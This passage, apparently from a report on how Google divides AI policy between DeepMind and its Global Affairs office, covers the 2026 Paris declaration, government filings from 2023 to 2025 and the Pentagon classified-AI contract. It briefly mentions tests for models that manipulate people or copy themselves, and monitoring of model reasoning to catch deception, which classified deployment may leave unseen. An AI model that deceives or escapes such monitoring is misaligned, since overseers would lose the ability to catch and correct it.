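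Much of this should have been easy for Google to accept. It already published the results of its own safety tests and used outside testers. At the 2024 Seoul summit it had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Paris Call cites as groundwork. Google was therefore not opposed to international declarations in general, which makes its absence in November harder to explain.

As far as is known, Google has not publicly explained why it stayed out, and nobody has reported who made the decision. A company's lawyers might object to two parts of the text. Signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, and governments agreed that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Google may also have preferred to wait for the American standards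 body that Hassabis had proposed, or to avoid differing publicly from Washington. But Microsoft and OpenAI also have good reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, and they signed, so pressure from Washington cannot be the whole explanation unless Google was more exposed to it or more cautious.

Google may instead have run out of time to clear the text. The Canadian government described the declaration as open to new endorsements. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as further signatories, though it no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google was still not listed, but a company absent on 10 November could have joined later without changing its policy.

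Google's decision on whether to sign the Paris Call would be unusually good evidence of who sets its positions, because the declaration covered the subjects Hassabis speaks about and companies had to sign it in their own names. Either Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, or Walker might have recommended signing or refusing, and Pichai could have overruled both. If Hassabis wanted to sign and Walker's lawyers stopped him, this would be the clearest case of Global Affairs overriding DeepMind on international policy. If Hassabis thought the declaration was too weak or badly drafted, the two offices may not have disagreed.

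### What Global Affairs did with the proposals

Walker knew about DeepMind's work on international institutions from an early stage. Ho and colleagues thanked him, among others, for "discussion and input" on their 2023 paper. The acknowledgement doesn't specify whether he commented on a draft or talked to one of them. Being thanked does not imply that he approved of the paper, because the same list includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Google's competitor Anthropic. But DeepMind's researchers are unlikely to have developed these ideas without Global Affairs knowing, and if Walker objected to the paper, he did not prevent its publication.

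Neither Walker nor his office is known to have publicly endorsed or rejected an IPCC, a CERN or an IAEA for AI. The closest Google has come to a company position is a reciprocity clause in its June 2026 white paper on an American regulator. That clause concerns relations between national systems, much less than Hassabis had asked for in 2023 or at Davos.

A third route into international discussions, outside both offices, was through James Manyika, another Google senior vice president, who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. In September 2024 he also signed a declaration on building a shared scientific understanding of AI, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*. The declaration had a similar aim to Hassabis's proposal for a scientific panel, but Manyika was one of 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed it, and his signature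 did not commit Google.

Global Affairs' silence could reflect either agreement or indifference. Until 2026, Hassabis's proposals required nothing of Google unless many governments acted first, so Walker lost nothing by leaving them unchallenged. Publicly rejecting them would have embarrassed Google's best-known scientist for no practical gain. Global Affairs also had its own reason to like part of the agenda, because Ho and colleagues expected international standards to reduce the friction companies face when national rules differ, and Google's lobbyists had wanted fewer conflicting rules for years. The two offices could therefore support common standards for different reasons, Hassabis because a race between nations would be dangerous and Walker because complying with many different laws is expensive. They would have had to settle their differences only when someone asked how strict the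 standards should be and who would enforce them.

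## Filings to governments in London, Washington and Brussels, 2023 to 2025

Google had to be more specific about standards and enforcement when governments in London, Washington and Brussels asked for its views in writing between 2023 and 2025. Google DeepMind answered the British government, while Google published its positions in Washington and Brussels under its own name or Walker's. If each office had its own policy, the London paper would be expected to call for firm rules and the others for weak ones, but the texts only partly fit that pattern.

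### London: a reply in DeepMind's name

In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary wrote to Google DeepMind asking, by the laboratory's account, for its approach to seven areas of safety. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* then listed Google DeepMind, not Google, among the six companies that had replied. Because the government chose which company to ask, the laboratory's name on the paper is weak evidence that anyone inside Google had assigned it the subject.

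Most of the reply describes what the laboratory did or planned to do. It was developing tests for four dangerous abilities: helping with biological weapons, manipulating people, carrying out cyberattacks, and copying and adapting itself without human help. It was also exploring a forerunner of the Frontier Safety Framework. Before training a model, staff would assign it a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of models already assessed, leaving a margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not doing much better than predicted. After training, they would apply the precautions for its category, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to convince an expert committee.

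In this paper, Google DeepMind asked governments for very little. It wanted them to agree on common principles so that national rules would work together, and it welcomed their help in building up an industry of outside assessors. It thought all frontier developers should follow a shared process for managing risk, but it did not ask for new legal duties, licences or a new regulator. It also wrote approvingly of Britain's white paper on AI regulation, which relied on existing regulators instead of a new AI law. On binding rules, the paper was hard to distinguish from one by Global Affairs.

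In one passage, Google DeepMind wrote that deciding how well a model must score before it is "safe enough" to release is a value judgement, which somebody has to make "in a legitimate way", but it did not propose who. A company that accepts this view has a reason to let a public body set the threshold, or at least to explain why its own choice is legitimate. Google DeepMind later set its own thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework.

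The reply also covers work that DeepMind did not run, including Google's security teams, its rewards for people who report software flaws, the Bard chatbot and planned features in Google Search. It mentions a company-wide Responsible AI Council of senior executives, probably the body that Walker's biography calls the AI Responsibility Council. People elsewhere in Google must have supplied this material or at least checked it. A later agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, also extends beyond the laboratory. It names DeepMind as the partner, but one of the projects is a version of Gemini for government departments, which DeepMind would explore with Google Cloud. In Britain, the name DeepMind seems to stand partly for Google's AI work as a whole.

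### Washington: Walker's hub and spokes

Google answered a US consultation in its own name four months before the London reply. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked how to hold the makers of AI systems accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments by the June deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*, and the leading companies gave it conflicting advice.

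Google and OpenAI disagreed most visibly over who should regulate AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a new agency that would license advanced AI. Google opposed a "Department of AI", as Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) recounts, and preferred a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement. A central body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, would advise the agencies that already regulate particular industries, and those agencies would regulate AI. Walker argued publicly that this arrangement suited a technology with such varied uses, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*.

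The argument is reasonable for most AI products. A bank regulator knows more about lending than a new AI department would, and a bad lending decision does the same harm whether or not software made it. The argument works less well for dangers that belong to no industry, such as a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon. No industry regulator obviously covers the developer of such a model, and NIST is not a regulator. According to Search Engine Journal, Google accepted that audits and certification could give the public some assurance, but stressed that they were hard to carry out and wanted them to focus on the main risks.

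The proposal also fits badly with the IAEA-style audits that Hassabis suggested that October. Such audits depend on governments that can make their own companies admit inspectors, and Google's plan would have left the United States without an agency that clearly had this power over AI developers. Hassabis put the audits in the distant future, so the two positions could coexist, but Google would have had to change its advice to Washington before it could help bring the audits about. It changed that advice in June 2026, when it proposed a dedicated regulator for frontier models.

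A second NTIA consultation, on models whose weights anyone can download, closed in March 2024. Google (2024) replied that "open" and "closed" are points on a spectrum, because a developer can release some parts of a system and withhold others, and that each release requires a judgement about benefits and risks. It gave its own downloadable Gemma models as an example and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Company filings regularly cited DeepMind's work by then, but that does not show that DeepMind's policy staff helped to write them.

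Three months later Walker (2024) published *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* under his own name on Google's company blog. He endorsed five bills in Congress and said other bills should support innovation, regulate what AI systems produce instead of how they work, balance copyright against the need for training data, fill gaps in existing law, strengthen existing agencies, adopt the hub-and-spoke model and aim for consistency. On the last principle, he counted more than 600 AI bills in the states and called for "truly national approaches", in line with international standards where possible. This came close to a request for pre-emption, but he did not ask Congress to override the states.

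Five weeks earlier Google DeepMind had called for a common, global approach to the safety of frontier models. Both DeepMind and Walker wanted consistent rules, but they differed on when to act. The Frontier Safety Framework is meant to catch dangers before they cause harm, whereas Walker wanted regulators to intervene "at points of actual harm". The two positions are compatible if developers do the early testing and governments deal with the consequences. But then nobody outside the company can require that testing, which matters most when the harm would be too large to correct afterwards.

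### The March 2025 response

By the following spring the White House, under a new administration, was preparing an AI Action Plan and had invited comments through two federal science bodies. Google answered on 13 March with the twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which carries the company's name but no individual's. DeepMind is named only in a footnote, in the title of a news article about its leaders' Nobel Prize. The response credits Google with SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated content that DeepMind had called its own tool in London. It does not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, although DeepMind had published a new version five weeks earlier.

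The range of requests is the best clue to who put the response together. Google wanted faster permits for power lines, looser export rules for cloud companies, copyright exceptions for training data, easier immigration for AI specialists and changes to how the government buys software. Google also asked the patent office to keep reviewing patents that the office may have granted by mistake. DeepMind's staff could well have drafted a paragraph on frontier models, but they are much less likely to have chosen patent review, which is the kind of subject that a central legal and policy department collects from around a company.

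Google's demand for pre-emption attracts the most attention. The company asked the administration to support a federal law displacing state laws that affect frontier models, and to replace them with a single national framework focused on national security. The month before, Hassabis had told Axios that AI rules had to be international because countries would otherwise compete. The two positions are compatible, since someone who thinks a single country is too small a unit for regulating AI has little reason to defend regulation by California. But if Congress displaced state laws before agreeing on a framework, frontier developers would have fewer duties for a while, and Hassabis said nothing in that interview that amounts to support for this.

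Google proposed that NIST and the Commerce Department create voluntary evaluations for the major risks. It wanted regulation to concentrate on particular uses of AI, and in a passage about foreign laws it wrote that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of the underlying models. A few weeks later, Shane Legg told Axios that AGI could and should be regulated. An AGI's safety would depend largely on how its developer built it, so rules for its use in hospitals and banks would miss much of the problem. On the natural reading, Google's and Legg's positions contradict each other, though they could be compatible, because Google wrote "generally" and Legg did not describe the regulation he had in mind. A legislator who wanted to require tests before the release of an AGI could have quoted Legg in support, but Google's filing would have weighed against the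 proposal.

On liability, Google and DeepMind were mostly addressing different questions. Google argued that whoever controls a step in making or using an AI system should be responsible for that step, and that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. In February, as DeepMind released its updated framework, Tom Lue had told Semafor that a company at the forefront of AI's capabilities also had to be at the forefront of safety (*Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025). Lue was describing DeepMind's own work, while Google was describing who should pay when something goes wrong. These positions are compatible, since a company can work hard to prevent misuse and still oppose being held liable for it.

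The two positions conflict less than the reasoning behind them. Google told the White House that a model's developer can often see little or nothing of how other companies use it, yet the framework lists filtering and monitoring of users among the developer's defences against misuse. Both can be accurate, because Google can monitor traffic to a model on its own servers but not to a copy of Gemma on someone else's. This difference would support a rule that ties liability to how the developer releases a model, but Google asked for a general exemption from responsibility for misuse, which is more than its argument justifies.

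### How far the response was deregulatory

In some passages, Google asked the US government to do more. It wanted the government to develop its own ability to test frontier models in areas where officials know things that companies do not, such as nuclear weapons and cyber threats. It asked NIST to research safety benchmarks, write guidelines for scaling up models responsibly and help build an industry of private evaluators. It cited progress toward AGI as a reason for new federal work on standards and safeguards. It also asked the new administration to keep existing limits on the government's use of AI, including minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

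The most developed of these ideas was "home government" testing, which Google summed up as "test once, run everywhere". A company whose model had abilities relevant to national security would show that it had worked with its own government on a narrow scientific assessment. Other countries would recognise the result and let the model onto their markets without testing it again.

There is a good safety argument for the scheme, because few governments have the classified knowledge to tell whether a model's advice on weapons would work. It would also make government testing of the most capable models normal, which it was not in 2025. But it would limit that testing too. A European regulator would have to trust an American assessment that it had not designed and that American law did not require. The arrangement would also suit Google, which would find it easier to deal with one sympathetic examiner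 than with many.

This part of the response is closer to what Hassabis later wanted than anything he said in early 2025. He said then that rules would work only if most nations agreed, while Google proposed standards that the United States and "aligned countries" would draw up. Fifteen months later, at the G7, Hassabis called for an American-led body that resembled Google's proposal. He may have moved toward the company's position as American politics changed. DeepMind's staff may equally have written the passage in 2025, in which case the company's position was already partly theirs.

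The response as a whole can still fairly be called deregulatory. The additional safety work Google asked for consisted of voluntary tests, guidelines and public spending. On state laws, liability, disclosure, copyright and foreign rules, it almost always wanted fewer or narrower legal duties for AI developers. The mandates it did favour would mostly apply to others. For example, it wanted the government to require open data standards in its cloud contracts, which would make it easier for agencies to leave Google's competitors.

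Google publicised only some of its requests in a blog post summarising the response. The post covered energy, copyright and pre-emption, and included a line about protocols for frontier risks. It left out AGI, home-government testing and liability. People worried about safety might have been interested in the first two and annoyed by the third.

Google's message varied as much with the government it was addressing as with the office that delivered it. In his June 2024 principles, Walker called the federal government's approach thoughtful and praised President Biden's executive order on AI. Nine months later, after President Trump had revoked the order, Google complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Walker had also written that website owners should be able to opt out of having their content used for training, a concession missing from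 the copyright passage in the 2025 response.

### Brussels: criticise, then sign

Walker took a similar position in Europe throughout. In November 2023, weeks after DeepMind's reply to Britain, he urged the negotiators settling the EU's AI Act to aim for the best AI rules rather than the first, Foo reported for Reuters. The final Act put binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and officials arranged for outside experts to write a voluntary code of practice explaining how companies could meet them.

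Google prepared early for the drafting. In June 2024 its subsidiary Google Germany registered its interest with the German parliament, under a title that translates roughly as "developing safety standards for AI models and ensuring international harmonisation". Hassabis could have used the same words, but the stated purpose was more ordinary. Google Germany wanted obligations that companies could put into practice and that matched the Act.

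By February 2025 Walker was calling the draft a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the same German register that is probably Google Germany's, objects that the draft went beyond the Act and would expose trade secrets, apply European copyright rules abroad and make companies report so often that safety staff would have less time for safety work. The paper also opposes mandatory third-party risk assessments because they would threaten confidential information and likely create a bottleneck. It says "independent testing should be preferred" but doesn't explain how that differs from third-party assessment.

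Some of these objections have merit, since a detailed public account of a model's defences could help attackers and there were few qualified assessors in early 2025. But the objection to compulsory assessment also shows the limit of the support for outside evaluation that Google DeepMind had expressed to Britain. The laboratory had praised outside evaluators and given some of them access to a leading model, but it could choose the evaluators and the terms, which a mandatory system would not allow. If the German paper is Google's, both offices favoured outside testing so long as the company controlled it.

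Google signed the EU's AI code of practice despite its objections. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google acknowledged that the final text was better than the first draft but remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. It objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews on 30 July, attributed the statement to Walker and noted that Meta was the only American technology giant to have refused. Google accepted the code in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

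The decision to sign is the clearest case in these years of Global Affairs announcing that Google would accept more regulation. It should not count for too much, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect three days later, and a company that refused to sign would still have had to prove its compliance another way. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that European officials had come to measure the code's success by American signatures, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. If so, Google's criticism in February and its signature in July were parts of one negotiation. The argument is plausible, but it would apply to any company that lobbied first and signed later, including one that sincerely thought the final version was better.

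DeepMind must have played some part in the decision, because it builds and tests the models the code covers. Lawyers could judge the copyright terms without DeepMind, but only its staff could say whether Gemini's safety tests would satisfy European officials. Google's statement did not mention DeepMind's staff. Google kept lobbying after it signed. When the European Commission proposed to simplify its digital laws that November, Google welcomed the proposal and asked for larger changes, as BetaNews' *Google calls on European governments to update tech regulations to embrace AI* shows.

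### Names, wording and approval

The table shows whose name is on each text and what position it takes. "None" means the text takes no position on the point.

| Text | Name on it | DeepMind's research | International coordination | Pre-emption | Developer liability | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Britain, October 2023 | Google DeepMind | Throughout | Common principles; compatible national rules | None | None | Developers' own tests, with voluntary outside evaluators |
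| Comments to the NTIA, June 2023 | Google; Walker explained them | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Audits and certification useful but difficult |
| Seven principles, June 2024 | Walker, on Google's blog | AlphaFold, as a benefit of AI | International standards where possible | Prefers national rules, without asking to override states | None; existing law should apply to AI | None |
| AI Action Plan response, March 2025 | Google | Nobel Prize, in a footnote | Standards with aligned countries; mutual recognition of tests | Yes, for frontier models | Not for misuse by customers or users | Voluntary federal evaluations; no repeat tests abroad |
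| Paper on the draft EU code, early 2025 | None; probably Google Germany | None | No application outside the EU | None | Warns of liability over copyright | Against mandatory third-party assessment |
| Decision to sign the EU code, July 2025 | Google; press reports credit Walker | None | None | None | None | Accepts the code; warns against slower approvals |

The wording of the texts is better evidence of authorship than the names on them. The hub-and-spoke plan appeared in Google's unsigned comments of 2023 and again in Walker's signed principles a year later. Walker ended those principles by calling AI "a breakthrough in creating breakthroughs", and Google opened its summary of the March 2025 response with almost the same phrase. Walker also wrote that AI was too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well. Google used a close variant of that line in its November 2025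 appeal to European governments, which BetaNews attributed to an executive called Weinstein. Walker also presented the June 2026 white paper on an American regulator, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AI-regulering VS*. People in a company often reuse each other's phrases, so none of these similarities proves much alone, but together they make it likely that Walker's staff wrote or edited most of what Google told Washington and Brussels.

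No comparable evidence links DeepMind's papers to Google's filings. The filings' passages on AGI, responsible scaling and dangerous capabilities use DeepMind's vocabulary, but by 2025 that vocabulary was common in AI policy work. Lue's change of job title is also weak evidence of a link. Semafor described him in February 2025 as DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, and by September he was its vice president of frontier AI global affairs. The two policy staffs may have grown closer, or DeepMind may just have renamed his job.

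None of this shows whose agreement was needed. Walker's name on the seven principles shows that he approved them, but not whether he needed Pichai's permission or showed DeepMind a draft. The laboratory's name on the London reply does not show that it could have sent the reply without Global Affairs, and the amount of company-wide material in the reply suggests that it could not. Hassabis and Legg did not publicly object to the March 2025 response, but they may have agreed with it, lost an argument about it, or never been asked. The response ends with a footnote stating that the document "is approved for public dissemination". This was standard wording for the consultation, and Google did not add who had given the approval.

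## The weapons pledge and the Pentagon contract, 2018 to 2026

Google gave up little in its filings to governments, and there is almost no record of who approved them. Its April 2026 agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work is better evidence of who holds power in the company, because Google had to make a single decision to sign or refuse, whereas two offices can publish different papers. The contract also covered a subject on which Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had all made written promises.

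### The promises of 2014 and 2018

The oldest promise dates from DeepMind's sale to Google. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, a TIME interview (Perrigo, 2025), reports that Hassabis obtained a pledge that Google would never use the lab's AI for military or weapons purposes. The same negotiations produced the short-lived ethics board. The pledge's text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how long it was meant to last or whether DeepMind could have enforced it.

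Google made its own promise in 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Fortune, 2026). The company then published its AI Principles, which ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and weapons designed mainly to injure people. The exclusion led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay by Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over the 2026 agreement. Walker had overseen the drafting of the principles, so support for the weapons clause was not confined to DeepMind.

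The third promise was a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. More than 5,000 people signed it, including Hassabis, DeepMind's other founders and Dean, and DeepMind also signed as an organisation. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons.

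This pledge was narrower than the AI Principles. A signatory could still work on military logistics, intelligence analysis or even a weapon whose targets a person chose. But "support" is a broad word, and Turner and the executives who stayed appear to differ mainly on whether it covers building a general-purpose model that an army might later put into an autonomous weapon.

### The removal of the weapons clause

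On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika announced in a joint post that Google had revised its AI Principles. The revision removed the list of applications that Google would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. They cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to The Next Web.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put his name to the removal of Google's weapons ban, but that doesn't show the change was his idea. If Pichai or Walker had wanted it, they would have had good reason to ask Hassabis to present it, because sceptical researchers were more likely to believe him than any other executive. But nobody is known to have forced him to sign, and he later defended the change in interviews.

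Hassabis gave two reasons for the shift in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). The first was that capable models had become widely available, so Google's refusal would no longer keep them from armies. The second was that Western democratic values were under threat, so Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, as in defence against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh the trade-offs.

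Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he replied. He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

The 2018 principles already contained a test of benefits against risks, as Hassabis said, but they also listed things Google would not do whatever the result of that test, and he had just helped to remove that list. Turner objects that a principle is something a person commits to in advance, so as not to be talked out of it later. Turner has the stronger argument on the ordinary meaning of the word. Hassabis's other reasons are more serious, since a ban written in 2018 could well have stopped Google from doing defensive work that most of its critics would accept.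 But these reasons are a better case for narrowing the ban than for removing it.

Google's military business was growing before the classified agreement. The Next Web lists a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, a Gemini chatbot for the Pentagon in December 2025, and Gemini agents on unclassified systems for the Pentagon's three million staff in March 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and other AI companies in 2025. The classified agreement extended this business to work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

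### The campaign against a classified contract

DeepMind's leaders defended military work to their staff before the contract existed. At a company meeting in January 2026, Hassabis said he was very comfortable with Google's approach, according to Claw Times, which retells a Business Insider report based on a recording. Tom Lue, who runs the laboratory's legal and policy teams, told staff that a "robust process" checked defence partnerships against the AI Principles. Claw Times also reports Hassabis as saying that Google would be "leaning more" into national security work, but Telecom Live's *As Google strengthens partnership with Pentagon* attributes that remark to Lue.

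The process could still stop a project. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, although it told the Pentagon that the reason was a lack of resources.

Later that month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give up contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI and xAI accepted terms that allowed any lawful use, while Google was still negotiating.

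Turner organised a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same two lines. By his count, more than 250 employees of DeepMind and Google Research signed. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* gives a figure of over 100, perhaps from an earlier stage. Turner chose Dean because he thought that Pichai would respond more readily to commercial pressure than to moral argument, and that Google could not risk losing Dean, who was also co-leading Gemini. Turner, a DeepMind employee, turned to the head of his own laboratory only later.

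In March Dean and seventeen others from DeepMind signed an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a court, in support of Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner also urged Google's legal department, which is part of Walker's division, to file a brief for the company. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did. Dean's signature did not commit Google, but the New York Times, in a passage that Turner quotes, reported that the brief had added to some Pentagon officials' concern that Google might back out of military work again.

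Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer the Pentagon instead. It had two limits:

- Google's AI would not be part of a system that selected and attacked targets without appropriate human control over each attack.
- Nobody would use it to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation.

The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to a review body that would advise on defence contracts. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to governments, would have two seats. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days but could not veto it. Google's AI staff would learn from a yearly report if management had overridden the body's advice. Turner hoped this would make it embarrassing to weaken the limits quietly.

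When the two men had lunch on 17 March, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not reply at first, then one referred him to subordinates, who liked the idea but warned that an answer would take months. He pressed for a decision and offered to fly to London, but again got no reply. Google signed before anyone had given him an assessment.

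This account comes from one participant, Turner, who lost the argument and resigned over it. He acknowledges that readers cannot check how he characterises private conversations, which he mostly declined to quote. Parts of the account have outside support, since the New York Times reported the petition and Dean's name was on a court document. The exchange with Hassabis and the policy staff has no such support, and neither does much of Turner's claim that senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign. Transformer reports the same assurances, but its source was one DeepMind researcher, who may have been Turner.

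If the account is accurate, Hassabis referred the proposal to specialists, neither rejecting it nor taking it up himself. That is a normal way to handle a long document from a junior colleague, and the specialists may have known things about the negotiations that they could not tell the colleague. But the proposal concerned the terms of a contract that Google was then negotiating, and the specialists apparently treated it as a matter for later in the year. They may have had little say in the contract, or may have already accepted its main terms.

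### The terms

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a deal allowing such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A company spokesperson described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

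Google has not published the text. The terms below come from press reports, beginning with one in The Information.

| Reported term | Practical effect |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" | The customer chooses the use, within the law |
| The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons unless people have suitable oversight and control | Records an expectation, but probably creates no duty |
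| Google gains no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations | Google cannot block a lawful use that it dislikes |
| Google helps to adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request | Google may have to remove safeguards that DeepMind built |

Several news reports described the second term as a ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation, unlike "shall not". The sentence also does not specify who decides whether oversight is appropriate, or whether that condition applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. Requiring a use to be lawful rules out less than it seems to because, as Nolan explains, US agencies can legally buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI.

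Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its agreement and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Still, Google appears to have obtained less than OpenAI, which had signed two months earlier under the same pressure.

The contract also affects DeepMind's safety rules. The Frontier Safety Framework relies partly on monitoring models, including the reasoning they write out before answering, which can reveal an attempt to deceive. Turner expects Gemini to run on servers inside the military's network, where Google's staff could not see this reasoning. He calls this a guess, though the Pentagon seems very unlikely to send classified questions to an ordinary Google data centre. The military could train its own people to do the monitoring, but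 none of the reported terms require this.

### The replies from Google and Hassabis

According to Transformer, Walker responded for the company on the day of the signing, writing in a routine staff newsletter that Google supported the "consensus" in the field on lawful use of AI. He did not mention a deal, and DeepMind researchers learned of it from news stories they shared in group chats.

The next day Walker defended military work in a memo, again without confirming the contract. He wrote that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). He also agreed that current AI was unsuitable for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. This is close to the contract's wording and has the same weakness, since Walker did not explain how Google would know if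 the Pentagon disagreed.

Google gave a fuller answer in October, when more DeepMind staff resigned. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company had safe channels for employees' concerns and a consistent process for public-sector contracts that included compliance with its AI Principles. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, includes the reply. But by then the principles no longer excluded weapons, so compliance with them meant less than in 2018. Weighing benefits against risks is also hard when the customer need not disclose what it is doing. Google could have judged the likely uses as a whole, but not each operation.

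Hassabis is not known to have commented publicly on the contract. Turner describes the signing before discussing Hassabis's remark that nothing had changed, so a reader could easily take the remark for a response to the contract. Hassabis made it in April 2025, a year before the signing. It is evidence of how he saw the removal of the weapons clause, but at most a clue to what he thought of the contract.

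Unlike in 2018, staff protest did not change the outcome. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, and Turner published his reasons in July. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position and that Google had closed many of the internal forums where they used to organise. The loyalty of DeepMind's researchers had given Hassabis some influence over Google in 2019, but there is no sign that he used it in 2026.

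### Overruled or in agreement

No published report identifies who approved the contract. Turner refers to Pichai as the person who signed it, but only in a passage about blame, and cites no document. Pichai could at least have stopped it, and the employees addressed their letter to him. Google Cloud sells to governments, so it probably ran the negotiations. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, belongs to neither DeepMind nor Global Affairs, so the decision may not have rested mainly with either office. Walker's lawyers presumably reviewed the terms, and his memo shows that he was willing to defend the contract.

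One reading is that DeepMind's leaders were overruled. They had promised for years to keep their work out of weapons, and Dean publicly took Anthropic's side while Google was negotiating. Turner knew of one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal. The managers who assured staff that Google would not sign may have believed it, which would mean that people above them decided otherwise. The contract's weak limits also suggest that anyone who asked for binding ones was overruled.

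The other reading is that they agreed, and in Hassabis's case the evidence for this is stronger. He helped to remove the weapons clause, argued that Google had a duty to work with democratic governments, and told staff in January that he was comfortable with the company's approach. His policy staff let a proposal for tighter terms lapse. He did not publicly object to the contract or resign over it. Each of these facts has another possible explanation, since an executive who has lost an argument often keeps quiet to win the next one. But he could only have been overruled if he objected, and nobody has reported that he did.

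Dean probably disliked the terms, since he had supported Anthropic, but he stayed after the signing and left only in August, to found a company. He may have threatened to resign, although Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that he never did. Pichai could have decided to risk losing Dean, particularly as the Pentagon had just shown what it would do to a company that refused.

Hassabis most likely agreed to military work in general, but his view of these terms is unknown. He spoke in January, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head, and his comfort with a review process doesn't mean he accepted a contract that lets the customer decide almost everything. He could have supported defence against cyberattacks and disliked the open-ended wording, but decided it wasn't worth a fight with Pichai, in which case he was neither overruled nor fully in agreement.

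The Pentagon's power also makes it harder to draw conclusions about Google's offices from the contract. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The other seven, which had neither DeepMind nor a promise from 2014, also signed. Google was also fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government, and Turner had listed them in a memo to senior colleagues among the reasons Google would give in. If Hassabis had run all of Google, the company would have faced the same threat, though it might have asked for better terms.

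## The 2026 proposal for an industry-funded US regulator

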